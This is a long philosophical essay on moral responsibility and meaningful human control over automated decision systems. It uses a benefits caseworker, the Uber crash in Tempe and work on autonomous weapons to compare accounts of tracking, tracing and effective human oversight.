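Some tools become so much a part of how a person thinks that "instrument" seems too weak a word. A taxi driver who always follows a navigation app may be excellent at finding her way with it but nearly helpless without it. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, discuss such "AI-extenders", which perform substantial cognitive tasks as part of their user's thinking but are not autonomous. A person, A, and an extender, E, form one extended agent, A[E], rather than a collective of two agents, A+E. The extended agent's actions are not collaborations, because the person-with-device is the only agent acting.

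The paper defines a moral agent as someone who can choose freely, deliberate about what she ought to do based on moral reasons, and act on the result. It then describes imaginary devices that affect these abilities. Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions lets him take them into account, and others can then hold him responsible in situations where they previously could not. A "smart" shirt gives Mari enough control over her impulses to choose freely. But Reko's scheduling assistant gradually takes over his daily decisions, so he loses control of his choices. Jari's memory enhancer gives him vivid memories of events that never happened, and he can no longer deliberate properly because he reasons from falsehoods.

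These thought experiments suggest that a worker's tools affect her responsibility as well as her abilities, though they don't show how often such cases occur. Software that highlights inconsistencies in an earnings record could increase what the caseworker can fairly be held responsible for, and a summary with invented facts could reduce it.

Telakivi and colleagues are less convincing on whose action it is. They count Riku's helmet as part of the agent but treat Reko's assistant as something outside him that suppresses his agency, because they hold that whatever gives someone the capacities of a moral agent belongs to the agent. If so, nobody could tell whether the software was part of the caseworker until they knew whether it had helped her. They also cite other philosophers who observe that the biggest questions about responsibility stay the same whether an extender is part of the person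 or only influences her. The benefits software is a doubtful extender anyway, because it ranks claims while the caseworker is asleep.

Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems with corporations and other organised groups. List and Philip Pettit had already proposed that an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act when the two differ. A company can meet these conditions, and Köhler argues that a Go-playing program can too, since it represents the board, aims to win and chooses its moves to do so. Responsibility requires more, including the ability to make moral judgements and control one's choices accordingly. List tentatively argues that AI systems might one day meet these further requirements, as he thinks companies do. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function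 as moral agents or if someone has taken on liability for them.

For now, the useful part of the comparison is that liability can be assigned in advance. Unlike a company, the benefits software has no money to compensate a wronged claimant, so the department can accept liability before the software processes its first claim, whether or not the software is an agent.

Two accounts from 2026 use the term "co-agency" for action that is spread across people, machines and institutions. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) develop theirs through the case of Noah, a boy whose handwashing during the pandemic became a compulsion. They composed the case from current observations in child psychiatry. Noah's therapists offer him a wristband that measures signs of stress and alerts him when he should use what he has learned in therapy. The therapists depend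 on sensor data they can barely check. Noah's family may learn from the alerts which situations upset him and start avoiding them, which would reinforce his anxiety, although nobody designed the wristband to do this. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility cannot be attributed to discrete actors, human or digital, because it arises in the relations between them.

They describe such side effects well, but they also call the organisation's decision to introduce AI the decisive moment, and note that the AI is never among those who authorise it. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because a clinic that authorises a badly calibrated wristband is surely a discrete actor. Their distinction between forward-looking responsibility and backward-looking accountability suggests the more modest conclusion that everyone around Noah may share a duty to prevent harm, while only some of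 them have to answer for a particular harm.

The other account, *From Assistants to Agents*, assigns accountability more readily. *Behind the Paper* explains that human decisions, institutional goals and technical design enable and limit an AI system's apparent initiative. The framework has four dimensions, which a companion piece, *From Fear to Framework*, turns into questions: who sets the process in motion, which decisions people have delegated and how consequential they are, who can review or revise them, and who remains answerable. In the benefits office, the software starts the process by presenting a claim with a finished letter, and someone may lose their income because of the decision. The caseworker has only a few seconds to review it, and her name is on the letter. The questions show that she is accountable for more than she can oversee, but the framework has no rule for correcting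 the mismatch.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that machines that learn can cause harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because neither the makers nor the operators can predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. As Nyholm summarises it, the programmers are not responsible because they cannot fully control or predict the weapon, the commanding officers are not responsible because their orders do not fully determine what it does, and it makes no sense to hold the weapon itself responsible because it cannot suffer punishment.

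Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. If someone chooses to use dangerous equipment run by a randomising algorithm, they are responsible for the harm it causes, even though they could not have predicted what it would do. He thinks a responsibility gap would require a machine that acts independently of people, which he accepts could happen if people lost control of advanced robots.

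Köhler distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. An officer who deploys an armed robot knowing that nobody can predict how it will behave is reckless, and is responsible for the result. But even a thoroughly tested system may carry a small risk that nobody can rule out. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler regards any harm as an accident for which it is right that no one is responsible. This is a good answer to Sparrow, because ordinary life contains many such accidents and nobody thinks each one reveals a gap in morality.

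It is less helpful when nobody can establish who took care. In a reply to Nyholm, *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (de Jong, 2019) argues that worries about gaps remain justified when several people are involved but not clearly collaborating. For the benefits office, this is a more realistic worry than a machine beyond human control. The vendor knows how the earnings calculation works, the department knows how much time staff have, and the caseworker knows what was on her screen. Each may have contributed to the refusal without knowing enough to prevent it.

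An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, describes a related "accountability vacuum", in which AI systems can do things that existing arrangements cannot attribute to anyone or remedy. It names three causes: no single actor controls the whole chain of events, the systems act faster than people can intervene, and the law has gaps. Like Timaite and Castelle, the article warns that blaming the system diverts scrutiny from the people behind it.

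Another reply is to hold a group responsible instead of an individual. Nyholm reports that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all users of self-driving cars collectively responsible for crashes, through a tax or compulsory insurance. They argue that crashes will be too rare for users to stay alert enough to intervene. They also argue that it would be unfair to blame only the users whose cars crash, because all users impose the same kind of risk and those few are merely unlucky. A benefits department could likewise repay wrongly refused claimants from a common fund. John Danaher objects that people also want someone to punish and may find no appropriate target when a robot causes harm, a problem he calls the "retribution gap".

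### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people who want someone to punish may settle on whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame despite having had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

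One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light only showed whether the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. They made a serious mistake, but the control panel's designers had made it an easy one to make. Blaming only the operators would leave the flaw in the panel uncorrected.

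Sparrow fears that nobody will be responsible, while Elish shows how people can hold the wrong person responsible when nobody seems to be. There is a similar danger in Nyholm's treatment of the Tesla case. He agrees with the company that the driver is responsible, but he assumes that the driver actively supervises the car and can take over in time. A company can say the same about customers who can do neither. The benefits department doesn't give the caseworker any more control over a decision by declaring that she "always makes the final decision".

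But not everyone who gets blamed is in a moral crumple zone. An operator who ignores a clear warning she had time to act on has done something wrong, even if others did too.

### One crash under each account

In March 2018, an experimental Uber car under computer control struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, recounts the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact but reclassified her several times. By design, it suppressed emergency braking and relied on the driver, who was not paying adequate attention, to intervene. The board also concluded that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division contributed to the death.

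The table applies each account to the driver. None of the philosophers gives these verdicts on the crash.

| Account | Who acted | Verdict on the safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration (Nyholm) | The driver and Uber's engineers, in collaboration with the car | Responsible as the supervisor on the spot, alongside the engineers |
| Instrument (Köhler) | Uber and the driver, using the car | Responsible for neglecting a user's duty to keep watch; Uber has separate duties as maker and employer |
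| Extension (Telakivi and colleagues) | The driver-with-car, if the car was part of her | Less responsible if relying on the car had weakened her ability to act; but a car that drives itself is hardly an extender |
| Group agent (List) | Uber, as a company | Responsible for her own part, while the company answers as a unit |
| Co-agency (Kropp and Renner) | A network of people, organisations and technology | One contributor among many; attention moves to whoever authorised the tests |
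| Moral crumple zone (Elish) | Many people, most of them far from the road | In danger of taking the blame for a braking design she did not choose |

Parks asks which party was in a position to recognise the pedestrian's need and respond competently, and answers that no one was. This excuses the driver too easily. Watching the road was her job, and nothing in Parks's account suggests that she was unable to do it. Köhler's account fits the case best, because it assigns duties to each party and lets both be at fault. The driver can answer for looking away, and Uber for a design in which only her attention could trigger the brakes, so that one lapse was enough to kill someone. Her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, since anyone who relies on a human safeguard should expect occasional inattention.

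By the same reasoning, if the caseworker had the full earnings record, enough time to read it and the power to correct it, she should answer for failing to notice that the software had counted wages twice. If she had only a summary and forty files left, the department should answer for the mistake, even though the wrongful refusal went out because she clicked.

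## What it takes for a system to be under human control

Deciding who is responsible for a wrongful refusal does not help a claimant who has already gone a month without money. It would be better to arrange the work so that somebody can prevent the mistake, and can fairly be blamed if they don't. Philosophers and campaigners call this "meaningful human control". They mostly agree that a person who only presses a button lacks it, but disagree about whether anyone has to be present when the system acts.

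### From weapons to hospitals and cars

Richard Moyes of the non-governmental organisation Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted a robust definition of such control "over individual attacks", but he and his organisation only sketched one. Researchers have since extended the idea to medicine, driverless vehicles and AI in general (Wood, 2026).

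*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known attempt to supply the missing theory of human control. It starts from the premise that being in the loop is not enough for control, since an operator may lack information or options, be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. It may be unfair to declare such an operator responsible, and hard to enforce that responsibility in a criminal court.

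Diplomats now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It appears in the draft *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of governmental experts that has spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Wood suspects that some states found the older term too political, and he sees the same idea behind both. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that someone can deactivate it in time or that it deactivates itself. None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack.

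The group agreed on a final report in September 2026. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair described a requirement of "control and human judgment", without the words "context-appropriate". Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, while Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegation says the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that countries agreed in November to spend two years developing an international instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Governments have therefore agreed on wording more than on a standard,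 so a hospital or benefits office cannot simply copy their decision.

### Guidance control

The philosophical account starts from actions that involve no machines. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) argue that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This control requires that the process that leads her to act be "moderately reason-responsive" and her own.

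A process that produces a person's behaviour is reason-responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead her to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to change what she does. A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors. The process behind his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason that he accepts. Fischer and Ravizza ask how the process that actually produced his behaviour tends to work. They do not require that he could have brought about different circumstances.

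A process is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for those effects, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are the brainwasher's. A person who knowingly decides an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her way of deciding, so she can't blame it for the result.

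Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines. If a caseworker decides with the help of a ranking and a summary, the process behind a refusal includes the software as well as her thinking. That whole process should respond to reasons and belong to somebody. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits this because it is compatibilist, which means it holds that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore doesn't automatically end anyone's responsibility.

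### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how a system can respond to reasons by borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained it. The classifier gave correct answers as long as the huskies were photographed on grass. To find the fault, a tester had to ask how it would classify a husky in snow.

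They then set two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet:

- **Tracking.** The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices stand between a person and the final effects.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and the possible effects of its use, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have "legitimate moral reactions" towards them because of those effects and their own role.

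In the benefits office, the relevant reason for granting a claim is that the applicant qualifies. To test for tracking, the department would check whether the software would recommend granting the claim if the applicant earned less than the limit and refusing it if she earned more. Software that counts some people's wages twice may pass this test for nearly everyone, but recommend refusing people who earned less than the limit and changed jobs during the month. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, and accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

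The department could meet the tracking condition without fixing the calculation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the department could send every claim from someone who changed jobs straight to a caseworker and use the software only for claims it can assess correctly.

Tracing is harder for the office to satisfy, because one person must meet both parts of the condition. The vendor's engineer might know that the calculation fails for people who change jobs, but assume that the department will check. The department's manager might accept that people will blame her for wrongful refusals, but believe that the software adds up wages correctly. Neither of them both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap in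 a similar military case, where programmers know a weapon's limits and commanders overestimate it.

Tracing can also lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. By the same principle, users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make that check unduly difficult. A pilot can inspect the cockpit before take-off but must rely on engineers and mechanics for much of the rest. If one of them was careless, responsibility may lie with that person instead.

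Anyone in the chain can satisfy tracing, so a well-informed policy officer could be enough to bring the benefits software under meaningful human control, even if the caseworker understood nothing about it. The two conditions can show that somebody is in control, but a department that wants to know whether the caseworker has reasonable agency has to look at her position separately.

### Whose reasons count

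Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose. In their view, a self-driving car should follow all traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's eccentric interpretation of them.

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio (2019) place people's reasons on a scale by how close they are to the system's operation. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains that distant ("distal") reasons concern why a system adopts a strategy, while near ("proximal") reasons concern how it applies one. Society's values are at the distant end and a driver's reasons are at the near end. In the benefits office, the legislature wants everyone who qualifies to receive money, the department wants to clear a backlog, and the caseworker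 wants to finish by five. A button that approves all the remaining recommendations at once would serve the caseworker's reason and possibly the department's, but defeat the legislature's.

The scale helps a designer notice this conflict but not resolve it. Here the legislature's reason should prevail, because only the legislature has the authority to decide who qualifies. In a hospital the nearest reasons may matter more, since a patient's distress can be a good reason to interrupt a procedure that everyone further away approved.

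A reason's position on the scale also doesn't show whether it is a good one. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons, which move people to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something. Others in the debate have interpreted tracking in terms of something close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track normative reasons, and that a design that tracks the wrong kind is morally problematic. A manager who wants to save money may be motivated to refuse doubtful claims, but software that reliably tracked this motive would not be under the right kind of control.

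Requiring a system to track normative reasons fits awkwardly with one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples. A commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gains an advantage from an unlawful attack. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it serves her reasons, bad as they are, and that she is plainly culpable. Under the normative requirement, the weapon would fail the condition even though she was clearly in charge. It may be best to use motivating reasons when investigating who controlled an outcome, and normative reasons when deciding what to build.

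Veluwenkamp also sees a conflict with moral theories on which everyone has the same normative reasons, as in many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. If everyone has the same reason to want a qualified applicant paid, the software's response to that reason cannot distinguish the policy officer from the caseworker or a passer-by. Tracking can therefore help decide who is responsible only if some reasons belong to particular people. A department can avoid some of this difficulty by using tracing to identify the responsible person and tracking only to judge the system's behaviour.

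### Limits set beforehand

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have called for human control over individual attacks. Wood argues that this amounts to a disguised ban, because it rules out every weapon that operates off the loop, including many anti-missile defences that people don't object to. If control had to be direct or simultaneous, there would also be something inherently wrong with firing long-range artillery, since nobody can call back a shell.

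Wood thinks people can control a system through the limits they set before it starts. In one example, an anti-tank weapon finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out with heavy machinery. She can also set it to shut down after an hour and require several sensors to agree before it fires. Each limit rules out some possible errors. Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. He holds that people must be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop.

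A benefits department could likewise let the software pay claims overnight only if the applicant's form matches the tax record and the award is below a fixed sum. A person would have decided which payments the software could make, even though nobody would watch them go out.

Wood also objects to tracking, using the example of his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F (22°C) and which then adjusts the heating automatically. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to a meeting. This gives Wood a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. An ordinary thermostat may seem too simple to count, so he also imagines a smart one that senses how warm he feels. It cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater, which is bad for his visitor. Wood says that he has meaningful control over the thermostat even if he can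 change the settings only early in the morning, and that he has used this control badly if he forgets about his colleague.

The example does show that a device needn't respond to moral reasons itself. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this, because they count the people who operate a device as part of the system. Wood and his thermostat together can respond to the colleague's condition, since he can set a higher temperature before she arrives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also agree with Wood that a controller needn't be close in space or time. His objection works better against their claim that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. As he points out, the law requires the people who use weapons to do that reasoning.

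### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if a competent user has decided what should happen and uses the system to bring it about. A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand over the decision itself. His main example is military software that recommends targets. An analyst sees the recommendation before she has considered the case, so it influences all her later thinking, and she may trust the software more than her own judgement. If she simply defers to it, Wood says, she isn't meaningfully controlling anything, even though she makes every final choice.

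A caseworker who approves each recommendation may have less control than an official who carefully set the rules for overnight payments and is absent when they run. This reverses the usual ranking, which places a person in the loop above one outside it.

Wood anticipates the objection that someone sets the parameters of a recommendation system too. He replies that the person who deploys a weapon must think through the whole engagement in advance, whereas the analyst gets involved only after the machine has produced an answer. This reply is weak because a commander can accept the default settings without thinking, and an analyst can study a case before looking at the recommendation. Extending and offloading are better understood as ways of using a system than as kinds of system. Wood partly concedes this when he says that design and training affect whether decision-support software improves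 a person's judgement or replaces it.

The distinction also depends on whose will the system extends. Even if software that pays claims overnight extends the department's will, it gives the caseworker no control at all. (Those who attribute agency only to the combination of person and machine would reject the idea of a separate will using a tool.)

### Changes after launch and unforeseeable conduct

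Wood's smart thermostat is also a good test of his own view. Suppose he sets it at seven in the morning, and his colleague phones at noon to say that she is coming after all. He hasn't forgotten anything, but he can no longer make the room warmer. Wood could say that he should have set a minimum temperature in case of visitors. That is sensible, but it only helps with changes he could have anticipated. He could also say, as he does about weapons, that people control the processes they set in motion but never fully control the outcomes. That is true, but he has lost the ability to change the temperature after setting it, which he would have kept with a dial on the wall.

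The loss matters more the longer a system runs. A shell lands soon after it is fired, so the gunner's information is usually still accurate. Benefits software might run for a year, and in that time the legislature could change the earnings limit or a large employer could start reporting wages differently. Wood accepts that a longer time between release and effect requires more extensive precautions, and he recommends narrow limits on where and how long a system operates. The GGE on LAWS includes duration in its draft for similar reasons. A department that cannot supervise the software could at least make the software's permission to pay claims expire every month, so that somebody has to check that the rules still fit before renewing it.

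Wood's account is harder to apply to systems whose conduct the user cannot foresee. He says that a system extends someone's will only if they know it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will bring about. But he also concludes that people who use potentially unpredictable systems still control them, as a soldier controls a grenade without knowing where each fragment will go. The comparison works only because the soldier knows roughly how far the fragments can travel. Similarly, a department may not know which claims its software will get wrong, but it knows roughly how much harm to expect if it has capped the payments and tested the error rate. If the software could start refusing people for reasons nobody had considered, the department could not estimate the harm and, by Wood's own standard of competence, should not use the software for refusals.

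He rules out systems that learn while in use, since people could not be sure of keeping ultimate control over them. This exclusion is reasonable, but it seems to apply to his smart thermostat, which uses machine learning to better judge how warm he feels. Whether learning threatens control probably depends on how far it can change the system's behaviour. A thermostat that can only choose temperatures between 65 and 75 degrees poses little danger, whatever it learns. The GGE on LAWS takes a similar position in its draft, which restricts only significant changes to a weapon's mission parameters.

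### Calvert's operational principles

Engineers need more specific instructions than "track the relevant reasons". To develop them, Calvert reviewed work on meaningful human control in defence, driving and healthcare, and on five related ideas such as certification and contestable AI, which people can challenge throughout its use. He consulted six experts about which ideas to include, and derived nine principles. The table turns each principle into a question for the benefits office.

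| Principle | Question for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Distinguish distant from near control | Who influences refusals through law or design, and who does so at the desk? |
| Tracing | Which person understands the software and knows that others may blame them for its effects? |
| Tracking | Does the software respond to the reasons that ought to decide a claim? |
| View the system as a whole | How do the software, the staff, the department and the law affect one another? |
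| Use the idea for both design and evaluation | Does anyone check the running system against the aims of its design? |
| Update at both levels | Can the vendor correct the software, and do caseworkers learn from experience? |
| Involve a broad range of stakeholders | Did claimants and caseworkers help to shape the system? |
| Clarify joint control | Which tasks belong to the software and which to the caseworker? |
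| Build in redundancy | What prevents harm if the software or the caseworker fails? |

Calvert then arranges the people and organisations around a system in three layers. The inner layer contains the technology, its user and sometimes a remote supervisor. The middle layer contains designers, trainers and the immediate environment, and the outer layer contains regulators, government and society. For each layer, a designer identifies who can exert control and checks whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so. This improves on frameworks that consider only the operator, because it would show that the vendor can repair the earnings calculation but the caseworker can't.

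The principles are less helpful for deciding whether control is good enough. Calvert admits that tracking is difficult to capture in the framework, and leaves designers to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. His healthcare example has the same weakness. He proposes that doctors review and approve AI diagnoses before treatment, and that the software alert them when its confidence is low, but he doesn't say how much time they should have or whether they should examine the patient's scans before seeing the diagnosis. So a hospital could follow his example and still end up with the will-offloading that Wood warns about.

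Calvert and Wood also disagree about learning. Calvert counts a system's ability to learn from experience as a way to increase meaningful human control, assuming the system will learn to follow human reasons more closely. Wood's caution is better justified, because a system can just as easily learn to follow the wrong thing, like the classifier that learned to recognise snow. Updates that a person has tested before release carry less of this risk.

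### Control before, during or after

Calvert reports a set of policies by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini that differ in when people exercise control. Under "boxed autonomy", people confine a system to certain conditions beforehand. Under "supervised autonomy", they watch it throughout and intervene when necessary. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Calvert also describes a framework by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues, which adds a period of oversight after deployment.

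Control beforehand suits systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene, or that do the same predictable task many times. The people who set the limits can take their time and consult experts, and they don't have to stay alert through a long shift. But they have to foresee the situations that matter. If the benefits department forgets about people who change jobs, the same mistake may harm every claimant who does before anyone notices.

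A person who controls a system while it is running can respond to facts that nobody expected, such as a letter from an applicant explaining that her employer reported her wages twice. This is the main argument for keeping a caseworker involved in claims that depend on unusual circumstances. The argument holds only if the caseworker receives the letter, understands it and can change the result before the refusal goes out. Otherwise, the department pays for the caseworker's time but gains little control.

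Exercising control after a system has made decisions lets people use evidence of how those decisions turned out. One refusal may look ordinary, but a hundred successful appeals from people who had recently changed jobs would show that something is wrong with the calculation. Calvert reviews work on contestable AI that recommends letting people affected by a decision request review by a human with the authority to change it. Such review works well if the department can repay the money quickly, but badly if the claimant has lost her home in the meantime, and it cannot help someone killed by a mistaken attack.

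Most departments can use more than one of these. Amoroso and Tamburrini have proposed "if-then" rules that link the task, place and manner of operation to the human action required. The benefits department could let the software pay simple claims within fixed limits, require a caseworker to decide before any refusal, and review a sample of payments and refusals each month. The official who set the limits should answer for the overnight payments, and the caseworker's name should not appear on the letters about them.

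## What can reasonably be asked of the person in the role

Suppose the department adopts this arrangement, in which the software pays simple claims within fixed limits and a caseworker decides every refusal. If she wrongly refuses someone, the department can fairly blame her only if the job allowed her to get the decision right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a person in her position needs. It takes the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and calls an overseer effective if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

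### Four conditions for effective oversight

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Suppose the caseworker is alert and keen to help, reads the whole file and sees that the software has counted some wages twice. If she clicks "reject recommendation" and the system sends the refusal anyway, the button is a pseudo-option and she has no causal power over the decision.

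Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response, even if she doesn't know everything about it. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes a case in which officials at the Dutch tax agency lacked this knowledge. In 2013, the agency began using an algorithm to label some benefits applications as potentially fraudulent. An official made the final decision about whether to treat an applicant as suspicious, but managers had deliberately chosen to show officials only the algorithm's verdict, without any evidence for it. The algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. Even a conscientious official with full authority to clear an applicant could not have told which flags were mistaken. Officials could examine the data after opening an investigation, but by then they often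 viewed the applicant very critically, and small errors on the form could lead to penalties.

An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Severe sleep deprivation can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Bangor University reports that Uber has launched a service in London with 15 self-driving taxis that carry human safety drivers. A safety driver may have working brakes and a clear view of the road, and want to avoid a crash. But if hours of uneventful watching would make anyone's attention drift, she lacks self-control, however hard she tries. She can still have self-control when she must act quickly, since Sterz and colleagues count even slamming a stop button by reflex as a real decision.

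Finally, an overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions may have all the power, knowledge and composure he needs, and use them to overturn high rankings of people of colour. More commonly, an overseer's intentions can suffer because her duties conflict. A recruiter may have to prevent unfairness in an AI system's rankings and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason to neglect the first duty.

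Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because it mostly consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. An employer should still check it separately, since skills can fade once a machine does the work.

### Responsibility plus good intentions

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This gives them the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". "Responsible" here means being in a position to answer for what happens, whether one does well or badly. The racist overseer is responsible but ineffective, while the Dutch officials were neither, at least for the mistaken flags.

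Epistemic access should include what the person could find out with reasonable effort, as well as what she already knows. Suppose the caseworker has the full earnings record open and plenty of time to read it, but looks at football scores instead and so doesn't know that the refusal is wrong. If responsibility required actual knowledge, her laziness would excuse her, which can't be right. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses a similar test. It counts evidence against a system's output as accessible if someone with the right expertise for the role could recognise it by making a proper effort. Evidence that is technically available doesn't count if the design or the workload makes it unreasonably hard to get.

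Even with this correction, a responsible and well-meaning person can make mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The pathologists had the final say, and in 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times, but 38 times it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one.

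The experiment doesn't show that such people miss most errors, but they could. Suppose twelve of the caseworker's refusals this week are wrong, and the only sign of each mistake is a small overlap between the dates on two payslips. She reads every file with normal care and finds three of the mistakes. If her competent colleagues would also find about three, she has done nothing wrong, but nine people still lose money they are entitled to.

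*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also divides the work into layers, in which some people check individual outputs, others monitor the system's errors over time, and compliance officers enforce the rules. The office could then prevent most of the harm even if the caseworker caught few errors, provided that someone noticed the pattern and had the calculation fixed. Measuring harm is the better way to judge whether the whole arrangement works, but the four conditions are more useful for deciding whether the caseworker should answer for a mistake that got through.

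Both papers allow for better and worse oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if she is effective *enough* for her context, though they do not try to say how much is enough. Treating it as a matter of degree is sensible, since people can know more or less about a claim and have more or less power over it. But a lot of one condition cannot make up for the absence of another, even though the formula joins them with a plus sign. Giving an overseer better information does not help if her stop button is disconnected. A department that wants to improve the caseworker's position should start with whichever condition is weakest.

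### Defeaters and operator contestability

General knowledge of a system may be little help in judging a particular output. The caseworker may know that the software is right nine times out of ten and still not know whether it is right in this case. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call a user "epistemically dependent" on a system if she can't easily verify its outputs independently. Understanding how the system works doesn't always solve this. An algorithm that decides by flipping a coin is easy to understand, but nobody can tell from this whether a particular result is correct.

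The caseworker would benefit from a defeater, a piece of information that weakens her justification for believing the output. A *rebutting* defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as a payslip showing earnings below the limit. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the system is unreliable in this case, such as a warning that it often miscounts the wages of people who have changed jobs.

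The difference can be stated in terms of probabilities. Let H be the claim that the applicant earns too much, and E the software's recommendation to refuse. In the definitions that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take from Matthew Kotzen, a piece of information D rebuts if it makes H less likely both with and without E:

P(H | E and D) < P(H | E) and P(H | D) < P(H)

A piece of information D undercuts the software's recommendation E if it reduces how strongly E supports H, the claim that the applicant earns too much. Kotzen measures this support by the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is higher the more the recommendation depends on whether H is true.

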